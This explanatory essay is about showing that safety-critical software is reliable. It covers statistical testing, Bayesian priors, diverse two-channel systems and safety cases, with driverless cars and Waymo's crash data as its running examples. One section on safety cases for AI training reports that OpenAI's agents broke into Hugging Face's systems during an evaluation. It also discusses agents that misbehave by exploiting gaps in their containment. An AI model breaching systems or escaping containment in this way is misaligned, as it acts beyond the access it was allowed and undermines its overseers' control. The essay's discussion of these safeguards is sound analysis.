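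A realistic trial would have caught this, since the software failed in the same way when investigators later ran it in a simulation with Ariane 5's actual trajectory. Better tracing from requirements to code wouldn't have helped, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' requirements.

This is a fair point in favour of trials, but someone has to choose what goes into a trial, and the tests of the units had left out the Ariane 5 trajectory just as the requirements had. After the rocket failed, the written design helped the board identify the conversion, the mistaken belief behind it and the other two conversions that the engineers had left unprotected. If the units had learned their behaviour, investigators could have reproduced the failure but would have had no such list.

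Programmers can also understand a requirement differently from the people who wrote it. Shaw retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described in 1986, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer had to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers who specified the system meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers took the phrase to mean settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the computer left the valve open and the reactor overheated. The programmers had written the code to meet a requirement, and a test based on their reading of it would have passed.

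Koopman answers that safety engineering includes much more than checking code against requirements. His 2025 definition includes hazard analysis, validation and feedback from systems in use, all of which can expose a bad requirement. He and Wagner also distinguish tests of the requirements from tests of whether the system works correctly. This answer is reasonable, but it means that some tests do more than confirm that engineers followed a process. The Ariane engineers would have learned something about the world that their documents had left out if they had run a test with the right trajectory.

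### How much a good process guarantees

Another objection is that nobody has shown how much a good process lowers the failure rate. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that good development practice can't justify claiming an extremely low failure rate. The evidence linking particular practices to reliability was weak, and two teams can follow the same practices and produce software of very different quality. Better evidence is hard to collect, because showing that a process produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours would require observing such software for billions of hours.

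This objection also applies to Rushby's reading. An assessor no longer has to connect the process to a failure rate, but still has to decide whether following DO-178C makes software 50 percent or 99 percent likely to be perfect. The assessor can't determine that directly from past projects, because software that has never failed may still contain a fault that nobody has triggered.

Defenders of the process can point to the safety record of airliners. According to Zhao and colleagues, the Airbus A320 and its siblings had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours each, and the safety-critical flight control systems of Airbus fleets had apparently never had a critical failure. That is roughly 150 million hours, more than any ground test could match. But software that failed on average once in 50 million hours, 20 times the permitted rate, would still have about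 a 5 percent chance of producing the same record. The record also became available only after millions of people had flown. And Airbus builds its flight controls from several deliberately different versions of the software, in the hope that they won't all fail at once, so it is hard to tell how much the design process contributed to the record.

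## The view that trials count as one part of a safety argument

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that either good development practice or running the software for a feasible time could justify claiming an extremely low failure rate. They and their colleagues have since worked on combining the two kinds of evidence. In their view, trials give some evidence of how often a system fails, but how much they prove depends on what someone could justifiably believe before the trials began.

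### What a million clean miles can prove

Suppose an assessor believes that the learned braking function will cause a crash either once in 100 million miles or once in a million, and rules out every other rate. The function then drives a million miles without a crash. It had a 99 percent chance of doing so at the lower rate and a 37 percent chance at the higher one. If d is her doubt before the drive, meaning the probability she gave to the higher rate, then Bayes' rule gives her doubt afterwards as

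0.37d / (0.37d + 0.99(1 − d)).

After one million clean miles, a doubt of 10 percent falls to about 4 percent, but a doubt of 50 percent falls only to about 27 percent. Two assessors could therefore reason correctly from the same drive and still disagree about whether to approve the car. The more doubtful assessor would need about 3.2 million clean miles to reach 4 percent.

More driving settles this disagreement fairly quickly if the worse rate is one crash in a million miles, because a car with that rate is likely to crash soon. If the worse rate were instead one crash in 50 million miles, a million miles without a crash would reduce a doubt of 50 percent by only a quarter of a percentage point.

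The formula uses the evidence that each rival view relies on. The 0.37 and the 0.99 come from the trials, and any design work gives a reason for choosing a small d. Someone who looks only at the trials still has to choose a value for d, and anyone who considers only the design work has to explain why a million miles of driving should leave d unchanged.

### The worst prior an assessor can't rule out

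Real assessors have to consider far more than two possible failure rates. The usual Bayesian method requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of rates before testing starts. Nobody has enough evidence to specify one, so statisticians often choose a prior that is plausible or makes the mathematics easy. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this adds unjustified assumptions. Those assumptions have little effect on the result when there is plenty of data, but they can dominate it when the trials produce few failures or none.

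In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and the method selects the one that gives the least confidence in the claim she wants to make. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues published a lower limit on confidence in perfection in 2015 that uses the same principle.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They imagined a company that aims to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who, before any road testing, is 90 percent confident that the company has succeeded. The assessor wants to become 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

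If the car then drives without a death, the prior least favorable to the claim has only two points. It puts the assessor's 90 percent exactly at the company's target and the other 10 percent just above the human rate. Moving the 90 percent to a safer rate would help the claim, because a safer car is a little more likely to produce a clean record. The claim would also be helped if the 10 percent sat at a more dangerous rate, because the trials would expose such a car more easily, whereas they can barely detect one that just misses the required rate.

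Write p for the rate she wants to claim, ε for the company's target, θ for her prior confidence in that target and c for the confidence she wants to reach. The clean miles she needs are then approximately

n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε).

With c at 95 percent and θ at 90 percent, the expression inside the brackets is 19 × 1/9, or 2.11, and its logarithm is 0.747. Dividing by 1.079 per 100 million miles gives 69 million miles. If she begins with only 10 percent confidence in the target, she needs 476 million. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, which used no prior, put the distance at 275 million. (An assessor with even odds on the target would need 273 million, so leaving out the prior gives much the same answer here as being undecided.)

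RAND's 95 percent and the Bayesian 95 percent mean different things. RAND's figure means that a car worse than human drivers would have at most a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, given its record and the assessor's beliefs.

A conservative assessor needs far more test miles once somebody dies. Suppose the same assessor wants to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. By the formula, 186 million miles without a death would be enough. Zhao and colleagues calculate that she needs 3.88 billion if there is one death. Her belief that the car is at least as good as the target is also consistent with its being almost perfect, and a death is very strong evidence against an almost perfect car. The worst prior therefore puts the 90 percent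 at the lowest rate she allows, one death in a million billion miles. Even if a company attributed the death to bad luck, it would have trouble driving enough miles to support the same claim again.

The most pessimistic prior also depends on the question being asked. If an assessor finds the most pessimistic prior for the average failure rate and reuses it to calculate her confidence that the rate is below a limit, her answer will be too optimistic.

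### When the software changes

The same study deals with updates, such as Tesla's move to version 15. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's whole record counts for B, and B needs no further driving. If she is 99 percent sure, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If she is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, roughly two and a half times what A needed.

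That follows from the assessor's assumptions, although it seems absurd because she knows more about B than she knew about A at the start. She began with 90 percent confidence that A had reached a very demanding target, perhaps because engineers had verified a safety system, but she has assumed only that B is probably no worse than A. If she has separate reasons to trust B, such as the same safety system still being in place, she should include them.

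A later approach tries to avoid collecting all the evidence before the first car goes into service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its cars in stages. The method gives a lower limit on the chance that the cars will get through the next period without a failure. The company keeps the risk small early on, and each safe period supports a stronger prediction about the next. This makes the demand for evidence more realistic, although some of the evidence still comes from driving on roads shared with the public.

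### A learned driver with a simple brake monitor

An assessor who wants to start with 90 percent confidence needs a reason for it, and a large neural network provides few. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a separate safety subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. The subsystem can work without machine learning, so engineers can verify it in the conventional way.

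Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, had already worked out how much such an arrangement can prove. They consider a system with two components, called channels. One is complicated and presumably contains faults, so its makers can claim only that it rarely fails. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that its makers can plausibly claim it is perfect.

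Here the complicated channel is the learned driver and the simple one is a radar-based monitor. The monitor brakes fully when an impact is less than two seconds away, which is the rule from the designed version. The car hits someone only if both channels fail in the same encounter.

Multiplying the failure rates of the learned driver and the monitor gives the rate at which both fail only if their failures are independent. If the driver fails in 1 dangerous encounter in 10,000 and the monitor in 1 in 100, independence would mean that both fail in 1 in a million. But if both fail in the same heavy rain, they might fail together in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the monitor would have added nothing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues write in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that it is well known that nobody can assume the two channels fail independently.

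Littlewood and Rushby multiply something else. A perfect monitor never fails, in rain or otherwise, so both channels can fail only if the monitor is imperfect. This gives the bound

P(both fail) ≤ P(learned driver fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

If the learned driver fails in 1 dangerous encounter in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the pair fails in at most 1 in a million dangerous encounters. The bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect monitor as if it failed every time the learned driver did.

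Multiplying the two probabilities requires that, once both are known, the learned driver's failure in a given encounter is independent of whether the monitor is imperfect. This is much easier to accept than independence between the two channels' failures. Rain varies from one encounter to the next and can affect both channels, but it doesn't change whether the monitor's code contains a fault.

A safety argument can then combine trials with verification. About 30,000 representative encounters without a failure would support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for the learned driver, at 95 percent confidence. Trials alone would need about 3 million to support a rate of 1 in a million. Engineers can instead close the gap between those two rates by reviewing a short program and proving it correct. Retraining the learned driver does not change that program.

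But the assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and her beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose one team built both channels and she can't tell whether it is good or careless. If it is good, the learned driver fails in 1 encounter in 100,000 and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. If it is careless, the figures are 1 in 1,000 and 19 percent. If she considers the two equally likely, multiplying her average figures gives about 1 failure in 20,000 encounters. Working out each case separately and then averaging gives about 1 in 10,500, nearly twice as many failures, because the bad figures occur together. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers a way to use only her separate beliefs about each channel, though the answer is more pessimistic.

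The monitor's makers must also justify the claim that it is perfect. That claim covers everything the monitor must do on real streets, so a radar that misses a person lying on the road makes the monitor imperfect even if its code is correct. A simpler requirement is to brake for anything that reflects radar, but then the monitor will also brake for harmless objects, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* explains that the calculation assumes the system has at least one guaranteed safe state. A reactor can shut down, but a stationary car, though fairly safe on a quiet street, is much less so in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

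### Putting the evidence into a safety case

The bound covers only one of the many dangers a car presents. Engineers collect evidence about all of them in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The main claim, that the car is safe enough for these streets, rests on narrower claims, and each of those rests on evidence or on still narrower claims.

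Part of an invented case for the car with the brake monitor might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned driver rarely fails to brake for a person | 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure | The encounters differ from those on real streets |
| The simulator is realistic enough | Engineers repeat some encounters on a test track | The track leaves out rain or crowds |
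| The monitor brakes when the learned driver doesn't | Code review, proof and tests near two seconds | Nobody wrote a requirement for someone lying on the road |
| The car stays within the conditions it was tested in | Limits on area and weather, with driving records | The city digs up a street |
| The makers will notice if they were wrong | Reports of crashes and near misses | The car doesn't record near misses |

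The simulated encounters on the first line count as evidence only if the claim about the simulator on the second line holds. A developer who announces only the 30,000 clean encounters leaves that condition unstated. Real driving can support several of the claims at once, but its usual limits still apply.

Developers don't have to invent this structure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) contains outline arguments for hazard analysis, a learned component, a safety monitor and changes to the system over time. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, does something similar for the machine-learning part of the case.

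UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, makes a safety case the central requirement. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported its publication on 1 April 2020 and explained that the 281-page document is "not a test". The standard concentrates on the quality of the developer's argument rather than prescribing technology and tests. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told the magazine. ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) describes the standard's long lists of prompts for subjects the developer should consider. The third edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, added driverless trucks.

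Koopman's involvement shows how much this view has in common with his own. Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600* lists testing as part of the standard, alongside risk analysis, the design process and tool qualification. Someone who thinks tests mainly check the design process can accept such a safety case, provided it doesn't rest on tests alone.

A completed case is still no guarantee of safety. The scope clause reproduced by GlobalSpec describes the standard's requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and states that design teams are expected to add to the prompts.

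### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers of language models have started to borrow the idea. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Including training matters because an AI agent that can use computers may do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

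On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on frontier models, the most capable ones. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI called this goal "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

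OpenAI's guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it in an isolated computing environment, and monitoring what it does. As 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague would write a dissent report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, could each veto the run. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

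The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage.

Containment has roughly the role of the brake monitor, since it should prevent harm even when the model misbehaves. But an isolated computing environment for an AI agent is far more complicated than a program that divides distance by speed, and OpenAI's advice to keep attacking its own environments in search of gaps suggests that it doesn't expect them to be perfect. It's also doubtful that containment meets the independence condition. A fault in the brake monitor doesn't make a learned driver more likely to overlook a pedestrian, but an agent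 may misbehave because it has found a gap in its containment. Its record in an environment without gaps would then understate the danger.

### Subjective priors and weak links

People who rely on trials can object that this approach makes the safety argument depend on opinion, whereas anyone can count miles and deaths. An assessor who says 90 percent instead of 10 percent reduces the driving the manufacturer must do by 407 million miles, and the manufacturer may well be paying her.

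Zhao and colleagues propose basing the prior on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. That would help with a familiar kind of shutdown system. There is much less history for brake monitors that supervise neural networks in cities, and the researchers admit that nobody yet knows how to support priors as strong as driverless cars need. Still, the objection applies to any decision based on trials. A company that puts a car on public roads for its first test mile has already judged that the car is probably safe enough, and it would be better to write that judgement down so that others can challenge it.

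People who rely on the design process can make the opposite complaint, that the calculations give trials too much weight. The formulas treat each mile as independent of the others, with the same chance of a death, but real miles come in clusters of similar roads and weather. Zhao and colleagues describe the assumption as an approximation and leave the effect of related failures to future work, so "conservative" applies to the choice of prior but not to every other part of the model.

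A weak claim can also go unnoticed in a long safety case. If the main claim depends on 20 others, each independently 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 82 percent. If one of them is only 50 percent likely, the chance falls to 41 percent, and a reader who has just approved 19 solid claims may not notice. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had missed the key dangers and had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

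That assumption was itself an informal argument from trials, and nobody had checked how much those 30 years could prove. It is also an example of a concern raised in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages them to reason towards the answer they want. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible precaution against this, though its author would still be a colleague of the people who want to continue training. The 2021 templates include a section for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false.

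Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same discussion, expects safety cases to help mostly by making the people who write them think more clearly. His example is a fault too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to appear once many people use the system. A developer whose system has passed many evaluations could easily overlook that possibility, but would have to address it to argue that the results prove the system safe.

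## How many failure-free trials a rare failure requires

Whether people rely on trials, the design process or both, they accept that a run without failures is some evidence of reliability. How strong that evidence is depends mainly on how rare the failure is. The calculation is short, but engineers still argue about when it applies.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the braking function fails with probability p in each encounter, and the result of one encounter has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through one encounter without failing is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n of them is

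(1 − p)^n.

An engineer who wants to claim that the failure rate is below p can ask how easily a clean record could have come about if she were wrong. If the true rate were p or higher, n clean encounters would have a probability of at most (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, she needs that probability to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. A claim of less than 1 failure in 10,000 encounters therefore takes 30,000 clean encounters, which is the figure used earlier for the learned driver with a brake monitor. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, as in the tables that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, drew up for engineers.

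The ten million encounters that trained the learned braking function don't count as trials of the finished function, because it was changing throughout. If its makers freeze it and it never fails in ten million new encounters, drawn as they would occur in use, they can claim a failure rate below 3 in ten million. That result can't rule out 300 failures to stop over the billion encounters of the 100,000-car fleet described earlier, though the true number may well be zero.

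Failures during the test increase the number of encounters the engineer needs to support the same claim, to about 4.7/p after one failure and 6.3/p after two. These figures apply only if she doesn't change the function after a failure, because she would have to restart the count for a repaired function.

Ladkin and Littlewood say their tables apply only if testers detect every failure and the distribution of inputs in future use is identical, not just similar, to the distribution in the test. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records contain no runs in that mode, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal operation. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's application, the software will fail there, even though every other input is as common as before.

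Ladkin and Littlewood also describe software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

Taken literally, the condition would rule out any claim about cars, because no two years of traffic are identical. Still, leaving even a rare situation out of the trials can hide a much higher failure rate. If the ten million encounters omit a situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 real encounters, and the function always fails in it, the true failure rate is at least 33 times the limit the makers thought they had established.

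### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Some engineers reject the formula because p is a probability and they see nothing random about software. A worn brake cable may hold today and snap tomorrow, but a program with the same state and inputs does the same thing every time. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, wrote that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". A frozen neural network is just as repeatable, so the same objection would apply to a failure rate for the learned braking function.

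The usual answer is that the randomness comes from the surroundings. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs come from the outside world, and nobody knows when the next one that triggers a fault will arrive. If the braking function always fails to detect a person lying on the road, the only uncertainty is whether it will meet one in the next thousand encounters, and the failure rate measures that uncertainty.

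Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give a better version of the objection. They accept that each run either succeeds or fails, but deny that the chance of failure stays the same from run to run. One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Applied to those hours, the formula would have supported a rate below one failure in about 11,700 hours.

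Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples ignore the conditions the mathematics requires. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, call the failure to sample dates properly "a textbook mistake". If the date affects what a program does, the tester has to sample from all the dates on which people will use it. For the counter, the tester has to treat everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial, because separate runs affect one another.

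The tester still has to know that the date matters. Daniels and Tudor point out that it is very difficult to identify everything in a program's environment that it depends on. With designed software, an engineer can at least search the code for places where it reads the clock. With a learned system, she may not find out that it has been relying on snow to recognise dogs until someone shows it a dog on grass. A failure rate makes sense for both kinds of software, but it is harder to be sure that a test of a learned system has covered everything that matters.

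Daniels and Tudor add that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours, because none of the copies shows what happens in the second hour. Likewise, if every car in a fleet restarts its computer overnight, a billion miles of driving will not expose a fault that appears only after three days of continuous running.

The method works well when its conditions hold. Littlewood and Strigini describe the software that helps shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in an emergency. Its failure probability had to be no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, a modest target because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to demonstrate that the software met this target. By the formula, 3,000 failure-free demands would be enough at 95 percent confidence, or 4,600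 at 99 percent. Demands on such a system can be a year apart, so it is reasonable to assume that one doesn't affect the next.

### An even chance of another clean run

The formula doesn't give the chance that a system will keep working. For that, an assessor also needs a prior, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what happens when she brings almost no knowledge to the problem. They describe her initial beliefs about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After a period t₀ without failures, her probability that the system will last for a further period t is

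((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

With a = 1 and b = 0, she begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the expression becomes

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is 1 in 11. If the braking function has handled its ten million encounters without a failure, the fleet has about a 1 percent chance of handling its billion encounters without one.

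Treating all failure rates as equally likely gives a lot of weight to terrible ones, and nobody is that ignorant about a product they helped to develop. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but they say a different choice wouldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Without other evidence, an assessor needs to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion. In another of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but is only prepared to test for 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before she starts.

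### Ten billion hours on test

Butler and Finelli of NASA applied similar reasoning to the traditional way of measuring reliability, which is to run copies of a system and wait for some to fail. If the average time to failure is μ hours and testers replace each copy that fails, n copies will take an average of μr/n hours to produce r failures.

Their example is a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. The table gives the average wait for just one failure.

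| Copies on test | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 114,155 |
| 100 | 100 million | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 114 |

One failure is far too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. They also concluded that neither repairing faults during testing nor running tests faster than real time would make the test practical for systems such as flight controls.

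The strict requirement behind these numbers is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at a rate of one critical failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems that could each fail.

Cars have an easier target. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the rate of one in a billion hours. Car makers can also put thousands of copies on the road, so counting failures is much more likely to work for cars than for flight controls.

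### Three questions about driverless cars

The best-known calculation for cars comes from RAND, the source of the earlier figure of 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates the distance needed to answer each of three questions, using human drivers' 2013 rates of deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The columns below give those rates per 100 million miles.

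| How many miles must the cars drive... | Deaths (1.09) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a failure, to show that their rate is no higher than this? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| to measure a rate of this size to within 20 percent? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| to show that they are 20 percent better than human drivers? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

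The 275 million miles are simply 3/p, with p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assume a perfect record.

Measuring a death rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence requires about 96 deaths. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the measured rate, which is 0.2 when x is about 96. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes longer still, because a small difference between two rates is hard to detect. If driverless cars have 20 percent fewer deaths, they have to cover 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95 percent confidence. If they have 5 percent fewer, they have to cover 215 billion miles.

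Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles, 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". This conclusion applies to deaths and, to some extent, injuries. In the same table, the fleet would need only two months of driving without an injury to show that it matched the human injury rate.

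These estimates also understate the difficulty because they treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if a company takes decades to beat a particular rate, human drivers may have beaten it too.

### A hundred cars or a hundred thousand

In an exchange on a system safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, accepted the arithmetic behind these figures but called the 400-year figure "just silly". He asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

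His claim about the pace was reasonable. Cars using FSD covered 29 million miles a day in the spring of 2026, and at that rate Tesla's fleet would pass 8.8 billion miles in ten months.

Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough to allow on the road in large numbers, not whether a car already in wide use has proved safe. He compared this with approving an airliner. Regulators know from the statistics that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but when they consider a new type, they must decide whether it will do as well or be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

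A large fleet makes the test quicker, but it exposes the public to the cars before their safety is known. At the human death rate, Jones's 100,000 cars would be involved in about 7 deaths a year, and 96 by the end of the measurement. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would be involved in about 68 deaths in the first year.

The difficulty of proving driverless cars safe isn't necessarily a reason to refuse them. Strigini mentions another RAND report, which recommended adopting them quickly despite that difficulty because roads would become much safer sooner. As he says, this raises an ethical question about moving risk between current and future road users.

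In the message already mentioned, posted the day before Jones's, Koopman worried that updates and changes in the places where the cars drive could invalidate earlier miles. He tentatively suggested that updates might come every week. He also warned that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by counting only crashes mostly the car's fault, or by comparing easy driving with an average that includes dangerous roads.

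Koopman called the RAND paper dated. Peter Ladkin, who had started the discussion, replied that he saw nothing dated about its questions or calculations. They don't disagree about much. In an earlier message, Strigini had accepted that the assumption of an unchanging car on unchanging roads is normally wrong, but he thought the calculation was useful as a best case. If the miles are too few even when all of them count, there is no need to decide how many to exclude.

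### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles, about 50 million of them in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That recent pace is roughly nine times that of the fleet Kalra and Paddock imagined.

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who caused them.

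| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact. Waymo's researchers described the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, including a comparison at 7.1 million miles in 2024, but the latest totals come from the company itself.

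With this many crashes, chance can't explain the difference in injuries. The figure for human drivers is more open to dispute, because Waymo has to construct it. The company starts with police reports for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. For injury crashes, it adjusts for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police.

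Removing that last adjustment would lower the human figure from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent. Location matters more, because Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Judging the San Francisco taxis by the Phoenix benchmark would lower their reduction from 90 to 66 percent. These choices affect the size of the advantage, but it would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high.

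An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar result. The IIHS read the descriptions of Waymo's crashes and kept those that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same four cities. Carrier Management (2026) reported 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, so, allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

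The study *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. One would expect this difference from a good driver, who has more control over hitting other vehicles than over being hit.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the comparison. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human during the study, and its taxis often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. But empty seats can't explain the lower number of crashes that injured pedestrians, which was 7 in Waymo's own figures, compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

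### What Waymo's miles can't show about deaths

As Clubic notes, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have been just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than the national one. With one death, it would need 435 million. The national rate also covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so it may be the wrong comparison for city taxis.

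The 11 billion miles needed to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement would take Waymo more than 50 years at its current pace. But if its cars are much safer than that, it could show fairly soon that they are safer than human drivers. Suppose their true death rate is 80 percent below the human rate. After 578 million miles, which Waymo would reach about a year and a half after June 2026, it could have up to two deaths and still be 95 percent confident of beating the human rate. It would have about an 87 percent chance of having no more than two. Kalra and Paddock were right to be pessimistic about a fleet of 100 cars, which would have needed 26 years to drive that far.

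The drop in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths too, but deaths might fall by quite a different amount. Waymo's advantage varies a great deal between types of crash. Its injury crashes at intersections were 96 percent below the human figure, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below. If deaths tend to happen in the types of crash where Waymo's advantage is smaller, they will fall by less than injuries.

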